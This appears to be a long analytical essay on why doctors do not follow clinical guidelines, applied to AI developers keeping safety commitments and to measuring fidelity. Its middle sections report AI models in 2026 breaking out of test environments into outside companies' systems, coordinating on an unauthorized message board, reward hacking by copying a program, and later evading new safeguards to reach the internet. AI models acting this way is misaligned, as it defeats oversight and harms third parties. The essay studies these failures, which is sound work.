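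Cabana and colleagues conclude that the right knowledge and attitudes are "necessary but not sufficient" for adherence. There is strong evidence that they are not sufficient, but calling them necessary goes too far, since some of the doctors Pathman studied adopted a recommendation they disagreed with. Cabana and colleagues accept that behavior can change without a change of mind, but they expect such changes to be less durable.

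Later researchers have mostly kept these categories. For example, *Barriers to and Facilitators of Adherence to Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2020) used them to sort findings from the Middle East and North Africa. *Barriers and Strategies in Guideline Implementation* (2016) added lack of skills and lack of a learning culture. Lack of skills is a useful addition because self-efficacy covers only confidence, and a confident doctor can still do a procedure badly.

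Lugtenberg, Zegers-van Schaick and colleagues (2009), in *Why don't physicians adhere to guideline recommendations in practice?*, studied individual recommendations rather than whole guidelines. They asked 30 Dutch general practitioners about 56 recommendations from 12 guidelines, reasoning that recommendations within one guideline can face different barriers. A doctor might readily prescribe the drug a guideline recommends but never find time for the counseling it also recommends.

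A more serious problem is that most of this research relies on doctors' own explanations. In *Perceived adherence and associated barriers to the national atopic dermatitis guideline*, a 2023 survey about eczema care, general practitioners most often blamed patients' behavior (65.6 percent) and least often their own disagreement with the advice (6.6 percent). Yet barriers of knowledge and attitude, including disagreement, were among those most strongly correlated with how well doctors said they followed the guideline. So the obstacle doctors mention most may not be what distinguishes those who comply from those who don't. Causation could also run the other way, since a doctor who has ignored some advice has a motive to find fault with it.

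### Vague and specific recommendations

Some recommendations are easier to follow than others. *Attributes of clinical guidelines that influence use of guidelines in general practice* (Grol, Dalhuijsen and colleagues, 1998) compared 12,880 decisions by 61 Dutch general practitioners with 47 recommendations from national guidelines. Over three months, the doctors recorded what they had done in each relevant consultation. They followed the recommendations 61 percent of the time overall, but the rate varied with the properties of the recommendation.

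| Property of the recommendation | Followed when present | Followed when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Vague and not specific | 36% | 67% |
| Controversial, or at odds with doctors' existing values | 35% | 68% |
| Requires a change of routine | 44% | 67% |
| Based on research evidence | 71% | 57% |

A specific recommendation in this study stated what to do, in which situation and for which patients. The gap in compliance between specific and vague recommendations was 31 points, more than twice the gap between recommendations with and without research evidence. Groups that write guidelines put great effort into reviewing the evidence, and these results suggest that they should also word their recommendations carefully.

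The study doesn't prove that doctors would follow a vague recommendation if it were made more precise. A recommendation may be vague because the experts couldn't agree or because the right treatment depends on too many things, and doctors might then struggle with any wording of it. It is also harder to judge whether a doctor has followed vague advice. Controversy, vagueness and disruption to routine had largely separate effects, but together they explained only 17 percent of the variation in compliance. The raters who classified recommendations as vague or controversial agreed only moderately at first, and the participating doctors had an interest in the project.

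Grol and colleagues called for controlled trials to establish causation. Thirteen years later, *How can we improve guideline use?* (2011) found 18 studies of the features that encourage use, only one of them a randomized trial. Most of the others were reviews or collected the opinions of doctors and experts. In some, doctors asked for flexible recommendations. This needn't conflict with Grol's result, because a recommendation can specify exactly what to do and also list the patients whom doctors should treat differently.

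### Why education alone changes little

Education can make doctors aware of a guideline, explain what it recommends and perhaps persuade some who disagree, but it can't provide an anesthesiologist at night, lengthen an appointment or ensure that a doctor remembers the guideline with a patient months later. Most guidelines face several barriers, so removing ignorance often leaves the others in place. Courses, printed material and educational visits to doctors have had mixed results, as has audit and feedback, which measures what doctors do and reports it back to them.

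Reminders are a useful comparison because they teach doctors almost nothing. *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (Balas and Boren, 2000) cites a meta-analysis of 33 studies in which prompting doctors at the right moment increased preventive care by 13.1 percent. The gain was 18.3 percent for flu vaccination and 5.8 percent for Pap smears. Many of these doctors presumably already knew about flu vaccines and needed only a prompt.

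Education sometimes works well. *Reducing physician voiding cystourethrogram ordering in children* describes a teaching program about an X-ray test of the bladder that doctors may order after a child's first urinary infection with fever. The share of pediatricians' orders that followed the guideline rose from 56.6 percent to 78.8 percent after the first stage of teaching, and to 88.9 percent after a second stage that reinforced it. Among other doctors, the share rose from 25 percent to 90 percent, then fell to 72.2 percent during the second stage. The study counted few orders each month and compared only before and after, so something else may have contributed. Still, it is plausible that the teaching worked, because it concerned a single decision and ordering fewer tests takes no extra time.

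Most recommendations take time, and they all have to fit into the same appointment. Suppose a doctor has 15 minutes with a diabetic patient who smokes. Advice on quitting takes three minutes, a conversation about diet and exercise five, a foot examination three, questions about alcohol two, and a medication review four. These figures are invented, but doctors are supposed to do all of these things. Together they take 17 minutes, which leaves no time for the sore knee that prompted the visit. Each recommendation is reasonable by itself, but the group that wrote it may never have considered the total.

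The American results fit this explanation. McGlynn and colleagues found that patients received 68.6 percent of recommended medication but only 18.3 percent of recommended counseling and education. A prescription takes less time than a conversation. However, doctors may also be less likely to write down a conversation, and counseling faces other barriers. In Cabana and colleagues' review, most of the surveys that found low self-efficacy or low outcome expectancy were about preventive counseling and education. The review also found that lack of time was not a barrier to referring patients for mammograms, which requires little more than a form.

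### When a doctor is right to depart from a guideline

Doctors should not always do what a guideline recommends. *Potential benefits, limitations, and harms of clinical guidelines* (Woolf, Grol and colleagues, 1999) quotes the Institute of Medicine's standard definition of guidelines as statements that "assist practitioner and patient decisions". A patient may be allergic to the recommended drug, have a second illness that makes it dangerous, or understand the benefits and refuse it anyway.

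The evidence may also come from patients unlike the ones a clinician treats. Balas and Boren report that only 4 to 13 percent of patients who have coronary bypass surgery would have qualified for the trials that established its value. The operation may well help many of the others, but their doctors have to judge how far the results apply.

Expert advice can also be wrong or out of date. For 25 years, doctors widely gave heart attack patients the drug lidocaine preventively, with no evidence that it worked. A doctor who refused would have looked noncompliant in an audit of common practice.

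Doctors also have non-medical reasons for departing from guidelines. Carlsen and Norheim (2008), in *What lies beneath it all?*, interviewed 27 Norwegian general practitioners in groups and found that doctors consider whether a guideline is trustworthy, whether it suits the patient, and whether they can feasibly follow it. Doubts about a guideline's trustworthiness or its fit with the patient can justify a departure even in a well-run clinic. By contrast, a doctor with no time for a useful test isn't to blame for omitting it, but the patient still goes without it, and the clinic ought to find the time.

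Compliance statistics often mix justified departures from a guideline with failures to follow it. Cabana and colleagues counted anything that limits complete adherence as a barrier, including disagreement that might have been sound. McGlynn and colleagues did better by checking whether each patient was eligible for each treatment, but no set of rules can cover every good exception. The ideal rate of compliance is therefore somewhat below 100 percent, and neither study establishes how far below. If a doctor records the reason for a departure at the time, a colleague can at least judge it later.

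### The 17-year lag

Writers on implementation often claim that research takes 17 years to reach practice. The number comes from Balas and Boren, who added up the length of several stages between original research and routine use. They took the earlier stages, such as the wait for publication, from separate studies by other people. The last and longest stage, 9.3 years, was their own estimate:

1. They listed nine procedures, including flu vaccination and mammography, with the date of a landmark trial and a later rate of use for each.
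2. They divided each rate by the number of years since the trial. On average, use had grown by 3.2 percentage points a year.
3. At that speed, a procedure that started from zero would reach half of eligible patients in 15.6 years (50 ÷ 3.2).
4. They subtracted 6.3 years for the evidence to reach reviews and textbooks, which left 9.3.

The calculation assumes that use grows in a straight line, and its 50 percent endpoint is arbitrary. Adoption times also varied widely around the average. Cholesterol screening reached 65 percent about 11 years after its trial, so by the same method it would have needed 8 or 9 years to reach half of patients. Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks had reached 20 percent after about 18 years and would have needed 45 years to reach half.

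Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that few measured the same thing. They point out that one of the studies behind Balas and Boren's total gave a range of 6 to 13 years. Using the whole range makes the total 17 to 23 years. Two other estimates were also 17 years, but they covered different parts of the process, so they don't confirm the figure. Morris and colleagues add that some delay is useful, because researchers need time to find out whether a treatment is safe.

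The Institute of Medicine's *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001) cited Balas and Boren for a lag of about 15 to 20 years, but many later writers have stated 17 years as a fact. *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?* (2025) argues that Balas and Boren's paper does not support such a definite claim. More recently, Khan and colleagues found lags of 13 to 21 years, with an average of 15, for five cancer control practices, according to *So what?* (2025). These estimates suggest that useful medical practices have often taken a decade or two to spread, but they give no good reason to expect 17 years in any particular case, especially outside medicine.

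### Findings to test in other organizations

Most of these results come from surveys and observational studies of individual doctors, who have more freedom to ignore a rule than many employees do. The percentages probably won't carry over to other workplaces, but several of the patterns might. An organization with records of what its staff do could test the following predictions:

- Well-publicized rules lose most people late. Managers could ask staff whether they know a rule, agree with it and have decided to follow it, then compare the answers with the records. They should do this one rule at a time, since two similar rules may fail at different steps.
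- Specific rules get better compliance than vague ones. An organization could pick half of its vague rules at random and rewrite them to state who does what and when. If compliance didn't improve, the vagueness was probably a symptom of some deeper disagreement or difficulty.
- Training helps mainly where people don't know the rule. A short quiz beforehand would show who lacks the knowledge, and compliance should rise much more among them than among those who already passed.
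- New duties crowd out old ones. When managers add a required task without freeing any time, compliance with existing tasks should fall, especially for those that involve long conversations or leave no record.
- The barriers that staff complain about most are not always the ones that matter. Researchers could collect the complaints first and then check which of them predict who complies.

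## What gets in the way inside an AI developer?

Most of the barriers that Cabana and colleagues collected from surveys concern what the individual doctor knows, believes and has time for. A doctor who decides to follow a guideline can often just start, but an engineer who decides to act on a safety commitment may need computing time from one team, a test from another and a later launch date from an executive. To explain failures at an AI developer, a list of barriers therefore has to cover the organization and its competitors as well as its staff.

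Health researchers have such a list in the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research, which Laura Damschroder and colleagues published in 2009. Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues (2022), in *The updated Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research based on user feedback*, revised it after a literature review and a survey of researchers who had used it. They note that many implementation efforts fail despite careful plans because of forces in their surroundings, which the framework sorts into five domains. Breimaier, Heckemann and colleagues (2015), in *The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR)*, applied it to a guideline on preventing falls in an Austrian teaching hospital. The details below also concern falls, but they are illustrations, not findings from that hospital.

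- The innovation is the practice that the organization wants people to adopt. Nurses may find a fall-prevention checklist too long, and evaluators may doubt that a test for dangerous capabilities measures anything.
- The outer setting is everything outside the organization that affects it, such as laws, funding and competitors. An insurer may refuse to pay for injuries from falls. A rival may release a stronger model.
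- The inner setting covers the organization's structure, communication, resources and rewards. A ward may have too few nurses at night, and a developer may promote people for launches.
- Individuals are the people whose actions matter, with their skills, motives and authority.
- Process is what the organization does to get the practice used. A hospital may train its staff once and never count falls again. A developer may publish a framework without naming anyone to apply it.

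The framework doesn't rank these factors. *Mental health provider and youth service users' perspectives*, a survey about a digital mental health service, counts 39 of them in the original version, so a researcher can fit almost any complaint under one. The framework's developers wrote *The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) User Guide* because they saw the framework being misused. Nobody appears to have used it to study a frontier developer, so its fit there is an inference. Much of the evidence concerns OpenAI, partly because OpenAI has published a detailed account of its own failures.

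### Immature tests

People who test AI models for dangerous abilities often can't see whether a precaution is being followed or be sure that it works, whereas a nurse can see whether a doctor is wearing sterile gloves and knows that they help. ExploitGym, a test that OpenAI used in the summer of 2026, contains 898 tasks that each require a model to exploit a software flaw. OpenAI discloses in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of its models before July, and that some may have no known solution. A failure on one of these tasks could mean that the model lacks the skill or that the task is impossible.

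The unsolved tasks also helped cause the behavior OpenAI was trying to measure. Its models rarely gave up, and some tried riskier and riskier methods when they got stuck. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that models discussed on an unauthorized message board during the July break-ins. This evidence comes from OpenAI's own logs, so it is good evidence about this test, but other tests may have fewer impossible questions.

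Test results also depend on the setup in which the model runs. After the break-ins, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise computer infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the production version of ChatGPT's system prompt (its standing instructions) and harness (the software that connects it to tools). The same model can therefore look safe in one setup and dangerous in another, so a commitment to test a model is incomplete unless it specifies the setup.

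OpenAI had left many of its usual protections off during these tests to find out what the models could do. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Anthropic's models were also running without the monitoring used on public versions when they broke into three companies during testing. Both companies had a sensible reason, because testing with every safeguard on can make a model look less capable than it is. But turning safeguards off to fulfill a promise to test a model's full abilities makes it harder to keep the promise to contain it, unless someone strengthens the test environment first.

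Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters that the tests developers publish before a release may not represent how people use the models, and that models inside the companies have not necessarily gone through much safety testing. Chan also suggested that missing safeguards and too little red-teaming had contributed to recent incidents, but cited no specific case, so these remarks are informed opinion rather than measurement.

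Frameworks can also become outdated. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 2023. In August 2026 the company was rewriting it because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that were hypothetical when its staff first described them.

### When does an update become a new model?

A developer that promises to test every new model has to decide what counts as new. Google's Frontier Safety Framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", as Gallagher quotes it. Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, on 12 February 2026. The company first said that the mode ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model therefore still applied.

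One week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, people had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. The timing fits that theory but doesn't prove it, and Gallagher writes from the perspective of the Midas Project, which was questioning Google.

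Suppose an engineer at Google had to decide in February whether the update required new evaluations. The answer would depend on what the engineer looked at:

- Weights: if Deep Think ran on the weights of Gemini 3 Pro, as Google's explanation implies, there was no new model.
- Product name: this had not changed either.
- Performance: this had more than doubled on at least one test.

Google's first answer relied on which model was running, although its framework refers to capabilities and performance. A model can perform much better without any change to its weights, for example when a company gives it more time to reason or better tools.

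Google could reasonably argue that a higher score on abstract puzzles is weak evidence of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. But to know whether dangerous abilities have increased, the company would have to run the very evaluations it is deciding whether to run. It can avoid this problem only by choosing in advance a sign that is easier to measure, such as a rise of ten points on a fixed set of ordinary tests.

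The case is good evidence that Google's wording leaves room for dispute, but much weaker evidence that it misled anyone at Google, because staff may have run every evaluation they should have. OpenAI had a similar dispute that month when it called its own wording on GPT-5.3-Codex "ambiguous". The Dutch doctors in Grol's study also followed vague recommendations much less often than clear ones. However, their patients' drugs did not change after the trials. If a manufacturer doubled a tablet's strength, it could not rely on the old trial for the new dose, whereas AI developers must repeatedly decide whether an old result still applies.

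### Release dates and rivals

When releases come close together, testers may run out of time even if everyone supports the tests. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro one week after the Deep Think update. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and by the end of the month had decided against releasing its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Suppose a full round of testing takes a team three weeks, and the company releases one model every four weeks. The team can keep up, but if the company adds a second line of models on the same schedule, the team has six weeks of work every four weeks. The company then has to hire more testers, delay launches or shorten the tests, and shortening the tests is the least visible choice. Release dates are public, but without figures on how long testing takes, outsiders can't tell how often developers face this problem.

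Competition makes delay more damaging to a developer, and it can also affect the judgment of whether a model is dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If finding that a model had crossed a threshold would force a ruinous slowdown, everyone involved has a motive to find that it hadn't. A strict commitment can therefore make it harder to reach an honest test result. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments under this pressure.

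Karnofsky was explaining why Anthropic had dropped a commitment to pause, so he had reason to emphasize the pressure. But the admission is unflattering for an insider to make, which makes it more credible. Gallagher also cites Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who told *Time* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* summarizes a November 2026 Axios report in which staff at OpenAI and Anthropic accused management of putting the race ahead of safety. Some critics go further and argue that the companies lack the will to keep their commitments. But companies don't always put competition first. OpenAI, for example, rated Astra as Critical and accepted delays to its research.

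Laws are also part of the outer setting, and could in principle push companies to keep their safety commitments. The maximum penalty under California's law is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher compares with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. A company might still fear the publicity or the investigation more than the fine.

### Many teams, shared systems and AI-written code

Developers train models in many environments. Each has a task, software in which the model can act, and a reward function, which is the code or model that scores the attempt. Many teams can build environments at the same time, and a mistake by any of them can teach the model behavior the company has promised to prevent.

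OpenAI found mistakes of this kind. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that during one training run, models increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and some received rewards for it. One model that had to recreate a program exploited a flaw to copy the original instead and got a high score. A company could have a clear policy against this behavior and still reward it in an environment with a broken tool, just as developers have accidentally trained models on their chains of thought. OpenAI has good evidence that its environments rewarded bad behavior, but it doesn't attribute this to having many teams at work, so that part of the explanation is an inference.

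Developers also have to apply safeguards to each kind of work separately. Before July, OpenAI's monitoring concentrated on the work the company thought most dangerous and did not cover the evaluations that led to the break-ins. OpenAI says its staff afterwards reviewed the suspended research case by case to decide what could safely resume. Some of it restarted under new controls, and some needed further changes first.

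Coding agents, which are models that write and run software, may create another barrier. They now write much of the code at leading developers, and they can't be relied on to protect a commitment that nobody has included in their instructions. Human reviewers also have more code to check. They can ask another model to help, but Chan described the AI tools that investigators used to review the records of the July incident as "super, super unreliable". This barrier is unproven, since no broken commitment has been publicly traced to AI-written code.

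Secrecy between teams is also hard to study from outside. Developers limit who can see model weights and unreleased research, partly because they have promised to protect the weights. These limits could keep a safety team from learning what a research team has seen. Information failed to reach the right people at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, but the company didn't give secrecy as the reason in its account.

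### Staff warnings at OpenAI before the July incident

People at OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem before its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face and other services in July 2026.

Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The company added no security measures in response. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), Business Standard's shortened version of a New York Times report, gives this account. The Times saw the messages, so the exchange is fairly well documented, but its account of what followed relies on the employees, whom it doesn't name.

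In late May, an internal team saw a model using the unauthorized message board and models accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to models using the board to move through the network. According to Sabin, the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the models' activity knocked out a shared service. The leaders of that response didn't know about the message board. They fixed the problems they knew about, and the cybersecurity evaluations resumed.

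Some employees therefore knew about the board, but the leaders of the July response never received that information, which might have changed their decision. The failure in the emails was different because the executives did receive a warning but kept to the schedule.

It is less clear who could have stopped the tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has an internal Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. A board committee oversees these decisions. According to the New York Times report, as relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), employees said that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the everyday security decisions, and that chief executive Sam Altman was not closely involved. The people on call evidently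 had the power to let a run continue.

The framework may not have helped anyone who wanted to stop the run. It requires safeguards before OpenAI deploys a High model, and also during development once a model reaches Critical. The model mainly responsible for the break-ins was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so unless it had reached Critical, the framework's main requirements didn't clearly apply to testing it. The two employees may have been asking for something that OpenAI should have done but had never publicly promised.

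Better monitoring would probably have helped. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. However, the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the comparison is biased in their favor. Nobody knows whether the monitoring available in the spring would have worked as well.

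OpenAI says that it has since changed how staff handle such warnings:

- It is writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.
- Automated alerts now go to researchers as well as security engineers.
- For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
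- Monitoring now covers all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. By November it covered all internal uses with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

The rule on pausing reverses the burden of proof. In June, the activity continued because the people on call saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause it, provided OpenAI classed the alert among the most severe, because they already knew the alert was real. According to Forlini, the company told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent, so the changes don't amount to an admission that the two employees were right.

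According to 凤凰网, OpenAI disclosed in September that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet. A review then found earlier cases of unauthorized access that nobody had noticed. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but recognizes it needs to move faster.

Outsiders had trouble getting OpenAI's attention too. In July, researchers at Hacktron, a security company, told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems. Stuckey disparaged their efforts in a shared channel, then apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, researchers at the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose a user's private ChatGPT conversations. Patrick Wardle, one of the researchers, said their report stalled in the official reporting program until he contacted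 Stuckey and friends at the company directly. These were ordinary software flaws, not breaches of a safety framework. Still, Wardle's experience suggests that the slow responses to employees described by 凤凰网 were not limited to a few difficult conversations with executives.

### Authority, rewards and personal risk

In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners working on the ethical and social effects of AI. Many described organizations that acted mainly under outside pressure and gave staff little formal credit for this work. An employee who spends a month fixing a safety problem may then have less to show at a performance review than a colleague who spent the month on a launch.

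For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed about two dozen people whose job was to bring AI ethics into technology products. They found decoupling, a gap between a company's formal policy and its daily work. Companies put product launches first, and ethical improvements were hard to express in the metrics companies used to set goals. Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships these workers depended on. Because the workers had little institutional support, they took on personal risk when they raised a problem.

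People with greater technical status don't necessarily have the power to act on their ethical concerns. In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software workers and interviewed 21 about such concerns. Company incentives or their own insecure position often kept even relatively powerful engineers from resolving a concern.

These studies appeared before Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and cover a much wider range of technology work than frontier model development. Their samples are small, and people with frustrating experiences may have been more willing to take part. The studies can identify barriers and explain how they work, but can't show how common they are at today's frontier developers.

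A dispute at OpenAI provides more recent evidence on personal risk. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their allegation that the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information more than once.

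The details leave the dispute unresolved. Korbak, the technical contact for an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, said that managers cited how Korbak had communicated with METR but gave no specifics and put nothing in writing. Wang said that the stated reason was opening an executive's email, and that the access was left over from earlier work. OpenAI replied that the violations went beyond dealings with an outside evaluator. One of its research leaders wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

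Colleagues may become more cautious even if OpenAI is right about the violations, because they can't easily tell which conversations with outsiders are safe. The three former employees warned of this effect, but they are hardly neutral, and a survey of the remaining staff would be better evidence.

More than a thousand people at leading AI companies signed an open letter in July calling for slower development, so ignorance of the risks can't be the main barrier for them. But signing a letter with colleagues is much easier than telling a manager that next week's launch should not go ahead, and it gives nobody the authority to stop the launch.

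Carrying out a commitment also depends on someone staying responsible for it. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had broken up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The report is so far only weak evidence that a commitment lost the people responsible for it, but reorganization was already a problem for the workers Ali and colleagues interviewed.

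### How well the clinical parallels hold

The clinical parallels in the table are inferences, some based on general features of hospital work. "Good" evidence means company records or public documents directly support the claim, while "moderate" evidence comes mainly from accounts by people involved.

| Barrier | Evidence from AI developers | Clinical parallel | Does the parallel hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
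| Immature tests | Good for ExploitGym; unknown for most other tests | Doctors doubt that a practice will help | Partly: evaluators may have better grounds for doubt |
| A model or its setup changes after testing | Good: one tendency varied more than a hundredfold between setups | A patient differs from the people in the trials | Partly: the patient differs, but the drug stays the same |
| Unclear trigger for new tests | Good that Google's wording is open to dispute; weak that it misled staff | Doctors follow vague recommendations less often | Probably |
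| Releases weeks apart | Moderate: release dates are public, but testing times are not | Too many tasks for one appointment | Mostly, though executives can postpone a launch |
| Rivals' releases | Moderate: insiders describe the pressure | Hospitals compete for patients | Weakly: hand washing rarely costs a hospital its market |
| Many teams building environments | Good that some environments rewarded bad behavior; the link to parallel work is an inference | Wards have different routines and equipment | Probably |
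| Code written largely by AI | No direct evidence of a broken commitment | No close parallel | No |
| Secrecy between teams | Weak: information failed to travel, but perhaps for other reasons | Staff lose information when shifts change | Partly: developers also restrict information on purpose |
| Work without authority | Moderate: older interviews and the OpenAI warnings | A nurse sees a skipped step but can't stop the doctor | Yes, fairly closely |
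| Rewards for shipping | Moderate: older interviews and the OpenAI executives' reply | Payment favors procedures over conversations | Partly: a launch can matter to a whole company |
| Personal risk for those who object | Moderate from older interviews; disputed in the OpenAI dismissals | A junior employee fears reporting a senior doctor | Probably |

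## How can fidelity to a safety commitment be measured?

Checking whether a developer kept a safety commitment means comparing its work with the promise, case by case. Knowing the barriers helps explain why a developer might fail, but doesn't show whether it did. Outside scorecards can't make that comparison because they rely mainly on published documents. A company could make it with its own records, and health researchers have worked out what to compare.

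### What to compare

*A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* (Carroll, Patterson and colleagues, 2007) equates fidelity with adherence, which has four parts: content (what people do), coverage (the share of intended recipients they reach), frequency and duration. For example, staff at a residential program for teenagers with drug problems logged their hours, and the logs showed that only about half the required time went to the prescribed activities. In an evaluation of a parenting course, trained coders scored videotaped sessions against the course's written model.

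Without data on fidelity, nobody can tell a bad program from one that staff carried out badly. Evaluators call this confusion a Type III error.

Carroll and colleagues also list four moderators, factors that can raise or lower adherence and so help explain a poor score. None of the paper's examples comes from an AI developer, so the last column of this table is an inference, with testing models for dangerous capabilities as the example.

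| Element | Meaning | What a developer could record |
|---|---|---|
| Content | What people do, compared with the written description | Which tests ran on which version of the model, with what tools, instructions and safeguards |
| Coverage | The share of cases that should get the practice and do | Every model the company trained, with or without a test result |
| Frequency | How often people do it | The date of each test, and of each update that should have triggered one |
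| Duration | How long they spend on it | Hours of expert red-teaming and the number of attempts allowed per task |
| Complexity (moderator) | How many parts the practice has and how clear they are | The number of teams that must act, and the undefined terms in the rule |
| Facilitation strategies (moderator) | Manuals, training, feedback and other help | Who received training, and what staff and computing time they had |
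| Quality of delivery (moderator) | How well people do it | A second team's results when it repeats a sample of the tests |
| Responsiveness (moderator) | Whether the people involved think it worthwhile | Anonymous staff surveys and requests for exceptions |

If the list of models comes from the testing team, it will leave out any model that nobody told the testers about. The records of the computers that train the models would be a better source.

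Carroll and colleagues treat quality of delivery as a moderator of fidelity, but they acknowledge that it is ambiguous and that evaluators could count it as part of fidelity if they had a clear standard to judge it by. Developers probably should count it, because a careless tester can run every required test the required number of times and still fail to draw out what a model can do.

A practice may still work if people carry out only its essential components. But when nobody knows which those are, Carroll and colleagues recommend fidelity to the whole practice. That recommendation applies to most tests for dangerous capabilities, since few developers could say which parts they could safely leave out.

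The framework was untested when it appeared. Three years later, *Systematic evaluation of implementation fidelity of complex interventions* called it the most complete one available. *A rehabilitation intervention to improve recovery after delirium in older people* cites a review of 20 studies that found the framework effective for measuring fidelity. But the delirium paper also added two moderators, context and recruitment, and dropped one item because the original paper gave no clear guidance on applying it. The framework is therefore more useful as a list of things to record than as a finished scale.

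### An example with 20 models

Suppose a developer promises to run a full set of tests on every model before internal deployment. In one year, 20 models qualify. The company tests 18 of them. It finishes testing 15 of the 18 on time and runs the full set on 12 of the 18.

| Measure | Models | Share of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at all (coverage) | 18 | 90% |
| Tested on time | 15 | 75% |
| Tested fully | 12 | 60% |
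| Tested on time and fully | 9 to 12 | 45% to 60% |

The last row is a range because the totals don't show how many of the three late tests were also incomplete. If all three were incomplete, the 12 full tests were all on time, and 12 models met every condition. If all three were full, only nine models did. If lateness had nothing to do with completeness, the expected number would be 10 (12 × 15/18).

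The company could truthfully announce 90 percent coverage in a year when it kept its promise for fewer than half its models. To replace the range with a single number, it would have to record which conditions each model met, instead of only totaling each condition separately.

These rates also depend on how many models count as qualifying. If researchers had trained five more qualifying models that never reached the list, coverage would be 18 out of 25, or 72 percent, and the share that met every condition would be between 36 and 48 percent. A company can also lower that count by classing a new model as an update, which is one reason the dispute over Google's Deep Think matters.

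Even an accurate percentage gives every model equal weight. If the two untested models were the most capable, 90 percent coverage could leave out most of the risk. It would make sense to report coverage of the most capable models separately.

### Completed forms and observed practice

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team is supposed to go through aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) tested it in eight hospitals in eight cities, including Toronto, New Delhi and Seattle. Complications fell from 11.0 percent to 7.0 percent, and deaths in the hospital from 1.5 percent to 0.8 percent. Thousands of hospitals then took up the checklist or expressed interest in it.

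Starting in July 2010, Ontario's health ministry made hospitals report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 216,000 procedures at 101 hospitals, half from before each hospital adopted a checklist and half from after. The death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant.

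The hospitals' reports seemed to rule out poor compliance as an explanation. In the first half of 2013, almost all of the 97 large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99 or 100 percent of operations. CMH's *Surgical Safety Checklist (SSCL)* (2023), one hospital's public record, reports compliance of at least 97 percent in every half-year between 2013 and 2019, and a completed checklist for all 7,548 operations in 2016.

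Observers in the operating room report much lower numbers. In one group of operations, teams held 99 percent of the scheduled pauses before incision and at the end, but they confirmed every item in only 13 percent of the pauses before incision and 3 percent of those at the end. Other observers watched 100 operations at a hospital that had taken part in the original trial and 100 at a similar hospital nearby. Teams carried out the final part of the checklist in 22 percent of operations at the trial hospital and 9 percent at the other.

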